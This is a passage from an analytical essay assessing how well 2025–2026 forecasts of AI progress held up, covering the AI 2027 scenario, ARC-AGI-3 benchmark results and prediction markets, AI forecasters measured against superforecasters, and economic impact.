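The experts' surprise is evidence about their judgment more than about how predictable the trend was, though it could also be a sign that progress could be forecast only a few weeks ahead. Time horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate the record would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year, and Todd forecast six hours. The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about 216 days, so they had in effect predicted a slowdown. If they had assumed the trend would continue, their number would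 have been much higher.

Cotra knew those measurements well when she published forecasts for 2026 on January 14, yet in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative". By the time of Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal seemed to have failed too, although it was harder to judge than she had assumed.

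Almost all the capability forecasts in this group that missed badly were too low. A consistent error is easier to fix than a random one, because a forecaster who always predicts progress too late can move every date earlier. If the future were becoming unforeseeable, we would expect the errors to grow and this correction to stop working. The record is too short to tell whether that is happening.

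### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is unusual in giving a detailed course of events that people could check month by month. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the figure between 70% and 90%. The increase doesn't show that progress sped up, because the second grading dropped some of the older predictions. The February figure was an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about compute.

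The individual results are more mixed than the averages. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company at that point. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

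Outside graders have scored such scenarios fairly well. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind, with the rest either emerging or too early to test. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examined a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It found three major predictions on track, four undecided, and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade.

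Forecasts of the milestones themselves have been less stable. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that during 2025 the scenario's forecasters pushed back their dates for superhuman coding, and that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland then moved them earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. Such changes aren't necessarily a fault, because a forecaster with wide uncertainty should expect to revise dates often. But if three months of news can move a date by well over a year, the date isn't yet precise enough for much planning.

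By August, Kokotajlo was more confident. He had extrapolated coding speed, time horizons and revenue separately and got nearly the same date each time. But he had guessed the inputs to all three calculations himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be.

### The case of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of hundreds of original turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and goals themselves. At the launch on March 25, 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI scored 0.26%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), and gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude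 Fable 5.2 on the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

Manifold is a website where users bet play money on future events. In June, traders in its market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put the chance of a model reaching that score at 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. Models reached it by November at the latest, so the traders had the timing about right but little confidence in it. Their 52% forecast had a squared error of 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have had.

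In May, Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* gave a 16% chance that a model would match the human baseline by the end of the year. The accuracy of that forecast depends on what software is allowed around the model. If the adapted setup counts, the forecast was bad, with a squared error of 0.71. If only the standard setup counts, it still looked good in early December.

Traders' forecasts varied widely. One put the chance of matching the baseline below 1%. Another expected AI to complete practically all the tasks by the end of 2026 but to score only between 4% and 25%. An AI could complete the tasks and still score low because ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores for finishing a game in fewer moves. A trader who played one game took 469 moves in total, fewer than the human baseline of 577, but scored only 76.6% because they used too many moves on a couple of levels.

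ARC Prize also changed its scoring rules while people were betting. At first it compared AI with the second-best human player on each level. In April it switched to the median player and let strong results on some levels partly make up for weak results on others, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

Anyone who looked beyond the official leaderboard had some warning. A comment on Manifold cited an experiment in which the older Claude Opus 4.6, run inside a fairly simple program, scored about 80% on the public games. Those games may have been easier than the private ones, but the result suggested that the official setup was holding models back. Models had also improved quickly on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and a Manifold trader noted that models had since passed the average person's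 60%. A forecaster who expected models to beat the new test as quickly as the old one would have done well.

So ARC-AGI-3 is a poor example of an unforeseeable event, even though the change was fast. Both markets had at most a few dozen regular traders, so their prices reflect the opinions of few people. Testing the horizon claim would also require comparable markets from an earlier year, with the same rules and lead time, and there are none.

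### AI systems as forecasters

AI might also lengthen the horizon by making better forecasts than people do. ForecastBench tests AI systems against superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and from data series such as prices and conflict statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

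One weakness of the comparison is that the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have answers so far, mostly those with the shortest lead times. This objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has a commercial reason to be skeptical. Someone who wants to know about AI in 2030 needs a forecaster who can predict several years ahead, and a good record over a few weeks doesn't establish that ability.

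Results from the forecasting site Metaculus were less favorable to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* finds that by May 2026 AI was approaching the accuracy of Metaculus users' combined forecast but remained far behind the site's professional forecasters. The professionals also lead individual AI systems on a live leaderboard examined in *AI forecasting in 2026*. That review cautions against relying on studies that test AI on past events, since information about the outcome can leak into the model's research.

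AI forecasters could help test the horizon claim even if they never forecast better than people. A human panel's judgment may shift between 2026 and 2028 as members learn, leave and change their minds. A research group could instead keep one AI system unchanged, give it current news every six months and ask it the same kinds of questions about the future. If its forecasts failed sooner each time, a change in judgment couldn't be the reason, though the group would have to allow for the system's training gradually going out of date.

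### Capabilities and their effects on society

Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed expected AI to cause no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. People did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, a little more than the 4% most forecasters had predicted.

Some forecasts predicted more social change than occurred. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the 2025 survey were about right on test scores overall, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention, which was its largest error, at least on the survey question its forecasters had chosen to measure it. They had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

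Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been correct, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. This combination is a serious problem for the horizon definition, because whether the future became harder to foresee depends on whether the question was about AI capabilities or the economy. AI went from failing at famous mathematical problems to solving them far sooner than most forecasts, while someone who predicted an ordinary year for the economy would have been about right.

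The success of such forecasts shouldn't reassure anyone too much, because a forecast that a slow-moving quantity won't change is accurate until the year it changes, and gives no warning. The tournament organizers also found practically no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, so a good record over three years is little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100.

LEAP's forecasts of AI's importance in 2040 covered a wide range. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% as much as agriculture, 11% as much as the rise of humans, and 30% that it would matter less than electricity. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Both groups expected somewhat more impact than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters' forecasts had risen about twice as much as the experts'.
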